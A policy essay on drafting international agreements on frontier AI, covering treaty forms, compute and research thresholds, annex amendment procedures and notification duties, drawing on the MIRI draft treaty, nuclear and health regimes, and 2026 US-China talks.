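# Designing enforcement, reservations and notification duties in international agreements on frontier AI

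## What these agreements are and where they stand in December 2026

An international agreement on frontier AI is an arrangement between governments to limit, monitor or coordinate the development of the most capable general-purpose AI models. It can be a treaty, which is legally binding, or a political commitment, which is not. Governments have so far made only political commitments on frontier development, and as of early December 2026 no treaty limiting it appears to be in force. Researchers have published draft treaties, the United States and China have opened a dialogue, and the G20, the US Congress and the AI companies are arguing over whether to go further.

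### Why states might want limits, and why they distrust them

Companies train frontier models by running enormous quantities of data through thousands of specialised chips. A model's size is usually measured by the number of calculations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence and has drafted a treaty for that purpose. A footnote in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft estimates that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, the first of them GPT-4. A few dozen very large projects are easier to regulate than an ordinary software industry, which is one reason people consider treaties at all.

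The reasons for wanting an agreement range from something close to ordinary financial and military prudence to a disputed prediction of global catastrophe. *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system for weaknesses, told G20 finance ministers around the start of September that AI-driven cyber risk is the most immediate threat to financial stability. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless states define which decisions stay with humans. He also conceded that concrete scenarios of an AI error starting or widening a war are still lacking. MIRI makes a far stronger and far more disputed claim, that a superhuman AI built anywhere by present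 methods would most likely end in catastrophe for everyone. On that view, a limit in only one country would not protect anyone, including that country's citizens.

Warnings can matter even to a government that rejects limits. If an AI system gets out of control in one country and breaks into computers in another, the second country may see it as an attack. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a similar risk in mind on 10 November when he described the US-China dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

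The obstacle is that a state does worst when it holds back alone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing while its rival holds back at 3, a race between the two at 1, and holding back alone at 0. Let *p* be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. Anything that lets the state see what its rival is doing can raise *p* above one half.

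If racing ahead alone is worth 5 and the other values stay the same, the expected value of racing is 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, which is more than 4*p* for any *p*. Better information no longer helps, because this state would cheat even on a partner it trusted completely. Only a penalty that lowers the 5 to below 4 would change its decision.

Much of the disagreement over AI treaties is about whether a country would gain by winning the race to build advanced AI. MIRI holds that nobody gains from building a machine that goes rogue. American officials often talk as though the winner would gain. "Whoever wins SI wins," President Trump told reporters on 20 November, using the administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence". Bessent said the same day that "we must stay ahead". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports both remarks. A drafter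 who cannot tell which view is right has to provide for both, with ways to check compliance and consequences for cheating.

### How a treaty comes to bind

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the rules for making treaties. A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs, which shows that it accepts the text and means to consider joining. Later it ratifies, which formally tells the other states that it consents to be bound, normally after approval at home. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve. Until it ratifies, a signatory has only a limited duty, under Article 18, not to defeat the object and purpose of the treaty. The United States, for example, signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, but it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

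A treaty enters into force only when it meets the condition set in its own text, often a minimum number of ratifications, so ratification by one state is not enough. Drafters can set that condition too high. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified.

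A state is a party to a treaty once it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. Article 26 then requires it to perform the treaty in good faith, which rules out following the wording while defeating the purpose. A state that had accepted a limit on the size of training runs, for example, could hardly claim to comply if it arranged for a company to split an oversized run in two and combine the results afterwards.

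A state is also responsible for its own breaches. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies and develops international law, set out the rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. If conduct is attributable to a state and violates one of its obligations, the state must stop and repair the injury. Private companies do most frontier AI development, and their conduct, unlike that of ministries and armies, is not ordinarily attributable to the state. If an AI treaty merely required each government not to train a dangerous model, a company could train one without its government breaching the treaty. The treaty therefore has to require each party to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from training such a model.

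Against this background, the latest understanding between the two leading AI powers looks slight. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent announced on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, though it does not rule out that oral ones have legal force. But without a text, nobody can establish whether either president meant to accept a legal duty, or what counts as a "major military action", which Bessent said AI must not take on its own.

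### Five terms, and how they hang together

A *reservation* is a statement a state makes on joining a treaty to exclude or change the legal effect of some provisions for itself. A *notification duty* requires a party to tell the others, or a treaty body, about a defined event, activity or law within a set time. In *consultation*, one party demands explanations or a meeting about another's conduct. *Verification* means gathering and assessing information to establish whether a party is keeping its obligations. *Enforcement* covers what the other parties or a treaty body may do to make a party comply after a breach.

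Suppose states A and B agree that neither will allow a training run above a certain ceiling, and a company in A starts one that exceeds it. Without a notification duty in the treaty, B learns of the run through espionage or by accident, if at all. With one, B receives a report, but A or the company decides what figure to report. Verification lets somebody check that figure against the chips, the electricity bill or the data centre's records.

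Reports make a limit easier to check, but the parties also need a way to respond when the comparison suggests a breach. A right of consultation lets B present its evidence to A and hear the explanation, which may be innocent, such as a faulty meter or a run that the company stopped halfway. If A's answer does not satisfy B, somebody must be able to decide whether a breach occurred. Otherwise B must either do nothing or punish A on its own judgment, and A, which denies any breach, will treat the punishment as the first real violation.

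A reservation can undo all of this. If A had excluded its military computing centres when it joined, and B had accepted that, A could carry out the same run in a defence ministry building without breaking any rule, and could race to develop frontier AI while filing every report on time.

### What exists and what is only proposed

The US-China track is the most active. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported Beijing's confirmation in May that the two presidents had agreed to government talks. The first session took place in September, within the existing trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit later that month, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents. They also made the talks a standing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to the White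 House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. The fact sheet gives the purpose of the talks as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and it places no limits on what either country may build.

*Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) described the White House Accord, a promise by companies to the US government, as a one-page voluntary pledge by six technology chiefs. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, has a treaty on AI, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Limits on frontier development exist only in proposals. One is the MIRI text. Another is the conditional AI safety treaty that Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025. It would require close oversight of development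 above a certain amount of computing, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if audits showed unacceptable risk.

| Instrument | Who takes part | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe framework convention on AI (2024) | States and the European Union | A treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law; no ceiling on frontier training |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | Two governments | Political commitments to talk and to warn each other |
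| White House Accord (2026) | US government and six companies | A voluntary pledge, not an agreement between states |
| MIRI draft agreement (2025) | United States and China first, others later | A proposed ban on superintelligence with limits on training and research |
| Conditional AI safety treaty (2025) | States, through their AI safety institutes | A proposal for audits above a computing threshold and a power to pause |

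The second row is far from the fourth, and MIRI does not expect governments to move from one to the other in a single step. It suggests that the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of major training runs, and only after that negotiate limits they can verify. The two countries have agreed to set up a channel, which belongs to the second stage, but the September fact sheet includes neither the first-stage promise nor advance notice of training runs.

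### The political positions

The Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI. Before a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina at the start of September, a White House official said Washington would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan reported. The meeting then reached consensus on principles meant to speed up innovation, investment and growth, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump repeated that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The argument is that rules would slow American companies and help China take the lead.

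Yet on 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for him and noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when talks on them would start. He spoke to a Fox News correspondent of "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. The two positions are compatible if he objects only to standing institutions and to rules for everybody, and does not count a bargain between two presidents as either. That reading rests on a few spoken remarks. It would also make an agreement harder to draft, because treaties usually create a body to carry out inspections and judge breaches.

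China's government asks for cooperation more readily. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and regards the talks with Washington as one route among several, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China does not offer to slow development in any of these statements, and in May the ministry described promoting AI and governing it as joint tasks. Beijing has an obvious reason for caution, since Washington claims to be ahead and a limit agreed now could lock in that lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce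 Department issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, which two Chinese ministries opposed. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quoted analysts who expect Beijing to respond to further restrictions with its own.

Other governments take intermediate or different positions. Canada signalled before the September meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules within the EU.

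Advocates of limits on AI want different things. MIRI wants a ban with inspectors and would recognise a right to use force, as a last resort, against facilities developing superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence. She was responding to a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people. According to VOA, Wang wanted researchers to leave the "default path", a much weaker step than a treaty. Ansari's party won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, but she is only one of its members, and its Senate majority is well short of the two thirds needed to approve a treaty.

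As of 4 December, the next occasion is the G20 leaders' summit near Miami, scheduled for 14 and 15 December (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*). Trump and Xi will probably meet there for the fourth time this year. The host's three priorities are lighter regulation, energy supply, and innovation in AI and other new technologies (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026, *G20*), so any progress on guardrails is more likely to come from the two presidents than from the group. Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). To include the United States, Britain will have to persuade a government that spent this autumn asking the G20 not to set anything up.

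## Choosing the legal form and defining the obligation

A government that wanted to turn November's "joint guardrails" into commitments other states could rely on would have to decide early what kind of instrument to negotiate and exactly what the parties promise to do or not do. A vague promise is easy to put into a treaty but nearly impossible to breach, while a precise one may be out of date before enough states have ratified the treaty.

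### Treaty, political commitment or framework convention

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most authors who want thresholds want them set in a treaty. Others consider ratification unrealistic in the short to medium term and would build on "soft law", which consists of non-binding resolutions, codes of conduct and technical standards. A framework convention is an intermediate option, a treaty in which states accept a general objective and set up institutions, then negotiate specific limits in later treaties called protocols.

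| | Binding treaty | Political commitment | Framework convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often years, through negotiation, ratification and entry into force | Days or weeks | Quicker to agree than a detailed treaty, but the limits wait for a protocol |
| Credibility | A breach is unlawful and can justify countermeasures | Rests on reputation and continuing interest | Weak until a protocol is in force |
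| Exit | On the treaty's terms, usually after notice | At any time | On notice, or by never joining the protocol |
| Domestic approval | Usually required | Usually not required | Usually required for the convention and again for each protocol |

States can leave a binding agreement, but its terms can require them to give notice first. The United States treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, and President Trump left it by announcement in May 2018. The following year he also left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a binding agreement that required six months' notice and a statement of reasons. The most capable AI systems take months to train, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, so six months' notice could give the other parties some time to react before a departing state finished its first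 unrestricted model.

Framework conventions have a mixed record on speed. States adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed to real cuts in the Montreal Protocol two years later. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not enter into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. The ozone negotiators were dealing with a few chemicals and a few large producers, and they could expect substitutes soon. Frontier AI also has few producers, but what the parties would have to give up is closer to the climate case.

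José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, favour a framework convention for AI because it can set firm duties where states agree and loose ones elsewhere. They acknowledge that it could end up too broad to have much effect, so they propose listing the intended protocols in the convention itself, with a timetable for negotiating each, and settling verification at the start. Even so, companies could train any model they wanted until the first protocol took effect.

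An arrangement without a treaty can still carry penalties. Robert Trager and others have proposed an international organisation that would certify whether states meet agreed standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips depend on similar certification. Such schemes work only as long as the states that control the chips support them, and a change of government in one of those states could end them.

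A written political commitment is the form of agreement the United States and China are most likely to reach soon. It could cover incident warnings or talks between experts, where neither side gains much by cheating. It would work poorly for a limit on training if either government believed that breaking the limit would let it win the AI race.

### The unwritten understanding of November 2026

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November is a political commitment in its weakest form, because nobody has published its wording. The public has only Treasury Secretary Bessent's account in a television interview the next day. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, he gave three versions: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no major operation "should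 be launched without a human being involved".

Suppose a commander orders a swarm of drones into the air and lets software pick the targets. The version about launching permits this, because a human launched the operation. The version about "any military decisions" forbids it, because choosing a target is a military decision. Under the version about major actions, the answer depends on whether the strike counts as major and whether one order at the start is enough to keep the swarm from being autonomous. In the press coverage, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, opened with the narrow rule on major actions, while Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) opened with the broad rule on any military decisions.

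China's position is even less clear. Xi's remark about keeping AI under human control, which Rediff quotes from Xinhua, does not mention armed forces. If a Chinese commander later acted contrary to Bessent's account, Beijing could reply that it had never accepted that account, and Washington would have no document to show otherwise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* reports that Bessent also left open whether the two sides had agreed on a written mechanism or a schedule for further talks.

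Spoken promises can bind states. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to its foreign minister's 1919 statement to a Danish envoy that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. But the minister had made a written note of the conversation, so the judges knew what he had said.

Governments can put a shared position in writing quickly and without a treaty. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House published a sentence affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the point. The sentence is narrow, and no mechanism exists to implement or enforce it, but both governments addressed the same subject in their own publications, so anyone can compare the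 two texts.

The Shenzhen negotiators' spoken understanding let the presidents agree without first arguing over what "major" means, which might have prevented any agreement. The governments still have to settle that question. A one-page text could define a major operation and specify whether a human must approve each strike or only the mission.

### What the duty attaches to

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's draft treaty in full, with commentary on each article. They chose to limit the computing used in training because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, though they would have preferred to limit those abilities directly.

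A duty framed in terms of *capabilities* would forbid, for example, any model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Better algorithms do not weaken such a rule, because it prohibits an outcome however it is reached. But a breach is hard to prove. It occurs only once the model exists, and the evidence for it is a test. Scholefield and colleagues describe these tests as immature. A small change in the wording of a prompt can shift the result, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who observes that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not show the model is dangerous. A model may answer questions about biology well and still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. A new prompting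 method can also make an old model perform much better, so a party could suddenly be in breach without having done anything.

If the obligation is defined by *training compute*, a training run breaches it by using more than a set number of operations. Disputes are then about what to count, such as whether to include the compute used to fine-tune the model afterwards or to run it. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues collected set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. All of these thresholds become outdated because developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability.

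Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose, and the literature is divided. Belfield, writing about domestic regulation, describes a threshold that rises so that it catches only the few largest projects. Scher and colleagues need one that can fall so that it keeps catching models of the same ability. Both are called frontier thresholds, so if a treaty does not state which purpose its threshold serves, two parties can in good faith propose revising the same number in opposite directions.

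A breach of a limit on *chips held* is the most tangible kind, because it consists of physical processors that nobody declared. Counting in H100-equivalents adjusts for faster chips but not for better algorithms, which let fewer chips do the same work. Holding chips is also weak evidence of how they are used, since the same chips can run an existing chatbot or train its successor. A chip limit therefore usually accompanies a limit on training.

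*Research* is the hardest object to define. Three people with a new training method and no unusual hardware might commit a breach. Scher and colleagues would restrict work that significantly raises the abilities of general-purpose systems or dramatically cuts the computing they need, along with the design of more efficient AI chips. They would exempt research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. That exemption would be hard to apply if a hospital team invented a way to train its scanner software on half the data and the technique worked equally well for chatbots. A division of the treaty's technical body would have to rule on such cases continually. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they include the restriction because limits on computing become less effective if algorithms keep improving.

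Duties of *conduct*, such as testing before release, are easier to apply, because the only question is whether the company tested the model before releasing it. The duty will go out of date more slowly if the text refers to the best current methods of testing instead of listing particular tests. But a duty to test doesn't by itself limit what a company can release, because the company could get an alarming result and release the model anyway. Belfield would let regulators refuse a release. He would also require notice and a risk assessment before training begins, which matters because thieves can copy a model from a company's servers before any release.

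Several of these objects work better together. In the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, the compute threshold only determines which models are audited, a step where errors do little harm. Auditors then judge the danger by examining the model and the developer's security and management. The threshold still has to be roughly right, though, because a developer just below it is not audited at all.

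### The numbers in the MIRI draft

Under the draft, parties ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. Any other run above 10²² FLOP needs a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs have no oversight. Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be kept in declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

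The ban would have covered models that already existed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 3×10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, and that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, and governments cannot recall them. The separate limit on post-training is meant to stop people from substantially improving them.

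The cluster limit and the training limits have to fit together, and simple arithmetic shows how well they do. One H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen of them, half of whose capacity goes to useful work, deliver

16 × 989×10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9×10¹⁵ operations a second.

Dividing each threshold by this rate gives the time an unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size would need to reach it. At 8-bit precision, which Scher and colleagues assume in their estimates, the chips work twice as fast, so the times halve. The draft's counting rule counts these lower-precision operations in full.

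| Threshold | Operations | 16 H100s at 16-bit | 16 H100s at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring line | 10²² | about 15 days | about 7 days |
| Post-training limit | 10²³ | about 5 months | about 2½ months |
| Ban on training | 10²⁴ | about 4 years | about 2 years |

The cluster limit therefore protects the ban, because few people would spend years secretly building a model that companies could already surpass in 2025. It does not protect the monitoring line, which someone with half a million dollars of hardware could cross unnoticed in two weeks. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far looked harmless. The post-training limit is more of a problem, because a patient group could post-train a powerful downloadable model beyond it in less than half a year on unmonitored chips.

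All of these training times assume that algorithms do not improve. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years after the treaty took effect, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 1.1×10²³ FLOP. The 16 chips could supply that in a little over five months, even at the slower 16-bit rate. After slightly more than four years, such a model would need only 10²² FLOP, the present monitoring threshold, and an unmonitored cluster could train it in two weeks.

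The restrictions on research are meant to slow this decline. It is uncertain whether they could, because progress is uneven. According to the same 2024 research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

### Fixed numbers or agreed levels of risk

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, argues that AI is changing too fast for any fixed threshold to last. He says parties should instead agree on levels of risk and on the response each level requires. A low level might require an exchange of information, and a high level might require halting the project concerned.

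The arithmetic above supports his premise. A treaty that set a fixed threshold of 10²⁴ could be too loose by a factor of nine after two years. Risk levels could stay in place while the evidence for each one changed. Some Western proposals take a similar approach. Scholefield and colleagues describe one, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, that would move work beyond a "tolerable" level of risk to a joint international laboratory and stop work at an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards exist.

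The drawback is that governments will argue every time somebody has to apply the scale. Two governments that distrust each other can still both count whether a training run used 10²⁴ operations. They are much less likely to agree that a particular American or Chinese model has reached level three, especially when that finding would halt the project. A state could always find the lower level and still consider itself compliant with the treaty.

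A drafter can combine the two. The main text could define the levels and responses, which should change rarely, and an annex could list the measurements that currently place a project in each level, such as a number of operations or a score on a particular test. Passing any one of these thresholds would put the project in that level until the developer showed otherwise. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar presumption. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not establish in time that a system met this definition, so the draft treats unauthorised development above the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. But combining the two only moves Liu's problem into the annex, so the arrangement depends heavily on how quickly the parties can revise the annex.

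### Keeping the annex current

By default under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. If every new threshold needed ratification, the parties would soon be bound by different limits. Treaties with technical content therefore often provide a simpler procedure for amending annexes or schedules. A state consents to this procedure when it joins, and later changes can bind it without a new signature.

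The Montreal Protocol separates *adjustments* from amendments. An adjustment changes the timetable or size of the cuts for a chemical that the protocol already controls. The parties must try for consensus, but if they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice. The parties used this procedure to turn the original halving of the main ozone-destroying chemicals into a complete phase-out, and then to bring its date forward. Adding a new family of chemicals requires an amendment, which each state decides whether to ratify. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases in 2016, and the United States ratified it in 2022.

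The Chemical Weapons Convention allows changes to its lists of chemicals to pass if no party objects. A party sends a proposed change to the Director-General, who heads the treaty's permanent staff. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 states, has 90 days from receipt to make a recommendation. If it recommends adoption and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days later. If any party objects, the matter goes to the full conference of parties. Changes to the main articles are much harder to make because a single negative vote blocks them.

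The parties first changed those lists after the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018. States submitted proposals late that year, the conference adopted them in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020. Even without an objection, the standard periods add up to about a year, as do those of the Montreal Protocol, where a proposal must circulate six months before the meeting that decides on it. At the rate of progress in the 2024 estimate, a compute threshold becomes two thirds less strict in that time. Some of the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review ask for a revision at least once a year, which these procedures could just about manage. The procedures are too slow for the revision "every couple of months" that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler want.

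Scher and colleagues allow much faster changes. If inaction would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of permitted clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Article XIV of the draft also lets the same two countries amend the main text by consensus. Other parties receive the proposed amendment with an explanation and can submit recommendations, but they have no vote.

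This is quick, and it protects the two governments whose consent matters most, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that a country such as India or France would be agreeing in advance to whatever the United States and China later decided between themselves. It could lawfully do so, but its parliament might object. The second is that the veto guards against pressure to relax the limits, as the drafters argue, but also lets either power relax them by refusing to approve a lower threshold. If either refuses, the old threshold returns on the thirty-first day, and a fixed threshold becomes looser as algorithms improve.

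Letting dissatisfied states opt out individually would solve the problem of consent but defeat the agreement's purpose. The 1946 whaling convention allows this, and Norway still hunts whales commercially under its objection to the 1982 moratorium. Whale stocks can perhaps survive one or two objectors, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, the world could not survive even one state opting out of an AI agreement.

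A better compromise would change what happens when the council is deadlocked. An emergency reduction in the compute threshold could stay in force unless both members voted to reverse it, while any increase would need the agreement of both. The treaty could also cap how far the annex may move without new ratifications, for instance at a factor of three a year and never below 10²² FLOP, so that legislators would know the strictest limit they were accepting. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricts adjustments to listed chemicals. Another advance as large as the transformer could still call for a bigger or faster reduction than the cap allows, and the parties would then have to go back to their parliaments.

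## Writing notification duties

Governments that have agreed on a limit still need to learn when a company is about to exceed it, or when a model has broken into a computer abroad. A bare promise to inform each other of serious incidents settles very little. An official who receives an alarming report has to know whether the event counts (the trigger), how long she has to report it (the deadline), what the notice must contain (the content) and whom to notify (the recipient). She will hesitate unless she also knows who else may read the notice (confidentiality) and what she must send afterwards (follow-up). The other government needs to know what it may do if it receives no notice (the consequence of silence).

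The right wording depends on the kind of notice. An incident notice reports something that has already happened, so it cannot be sent until someone discovers the event. Advance notice covers planned activity, such as a large training run or a new data centre, and is due a set time before the activity starts. Notice of a new law lets other parties see whether a government has given itself the powers to keep its promises, and it can take weeks without harm.

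Four existing regimes fill in the parts very differently.

| | Nuclear accident convention (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005) | New START (2011–2026) | WTO subsidy rules (1995) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that could matter for radiological safety in another state | A listed disease, or an event that meets two of four criteria | Listed events, such as a missile leaving its factory | Any subsidy to particular firms or industries |
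| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify | Fixed for each event, often five days afterwards | 30 June, in practice every second year |
| Recipient | Affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | World Health Organization (WHO) | The other side's notification centre | A WTO committee |
| Confidentiality | The sender may mark information confidential | WHO shares it with other states under set conditions | Details secret, totals published | Public |
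| If a state is silent | No penalty | WHO may act on other sources and ask questions | The other side may respond in kind | Another member may report the subsidy |

### Accidents and outbreaks

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident on the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms went off that morning at a nuclear plant in Sweden. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a notice covering the time and place of the accident, its likely cause, the weather, the measurements taken and the steps planned to protect people. Each party must also name a contact point that is reachable at all hours.

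The weakest part of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is its trigger for reporting. A state must report only a release that could be of radiological safety significance for another state, and the state where the accident happened makes that judgment first. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of an event that could explain it, and none did. A large group of scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied any accident. Since the amounts that reached Europe were too small to endanger health, Russia may have had no duty to report even if the scientists were right. An AI treaty with a similar trigger would not cover a model that enters a foreign network and, as far as anyone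 can tell, does no damage.

The International Health Regulations leave less to one government's judgment of what is significant. Officials must always report four diseases, including smallpox and any new type of human influenza. For other events they use a decision instrument, a one-page chart that asks whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread across borders, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, then 24 hours after the assessment to notify.

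The chart has not made states notify WHO promptly. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. WHO asked Beijing for information the next day and received some on 3 January. On 10 January 2025, sources in Tanzania told WHO about suspected cases of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. WHO announced them on 14 January. The government replied that its tests were negative, but the president confirmed an outbreak on 20 January.

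WHO could act in both cases because the regulations let it use information from sources other than the government and then require a reply. The nuclear accident convention gives the IAEA no comparable procedure, and in 2017 the agency could do little more than ask. The health model partly fits AI, because victims, security firms and employees will often see an incident before any ministry does. But only the developer may hold the records that show which model broke into a system, whereas laboratories in many countries can identify a virus from a sample.

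### Missiles, building sites and training runs

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, left the two governments little discretion over notification. It listed the events they had to report and set a deadline and standard format for each. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory, and both sides had five days to report most changes in the status or location of a weapon. The two governments sent these notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they had created in 1987 and staffed day and night. They exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023.

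That system worked for twelve years and then stopped within months. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. In June the United States responded by ending updates on its missiles and launchers, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. One duty continued under a separate 1988 agreement, which requires each side to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving notice, and the United States did the same. Both acted out of self-interest, since neither wanted the other to mistake a test for an attack. A drafter could likewise put the most urgent AI notices in a separate agreement, so that a dispute over training limits does not end them too.

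The 1988 agreement is also a good guide to what a notice should contain. A launch notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area of the warheads, but no details of the missile's design. A notice of a training run could similarly give the site, the start date, the expected number of operations and a contact, without describing the training method.

Timing matters more for a training run than for most of what New START covered. Take a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents that puts half their capacity to useful work. It performs

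100,000 × 989×10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 4.9×10¹⁹ operations a second,

and reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about 56 hours. A party that had five days to report the crossing of that line could comply perfectly and still tell the others more than a week after the run began, five days after it had passed the line. The duty therefore has to attach to the planned size of the run. Because plans change, it also needs a second trigger, such as the moment the running total reaches half the threshold, for a run that grows beyond its original plan.

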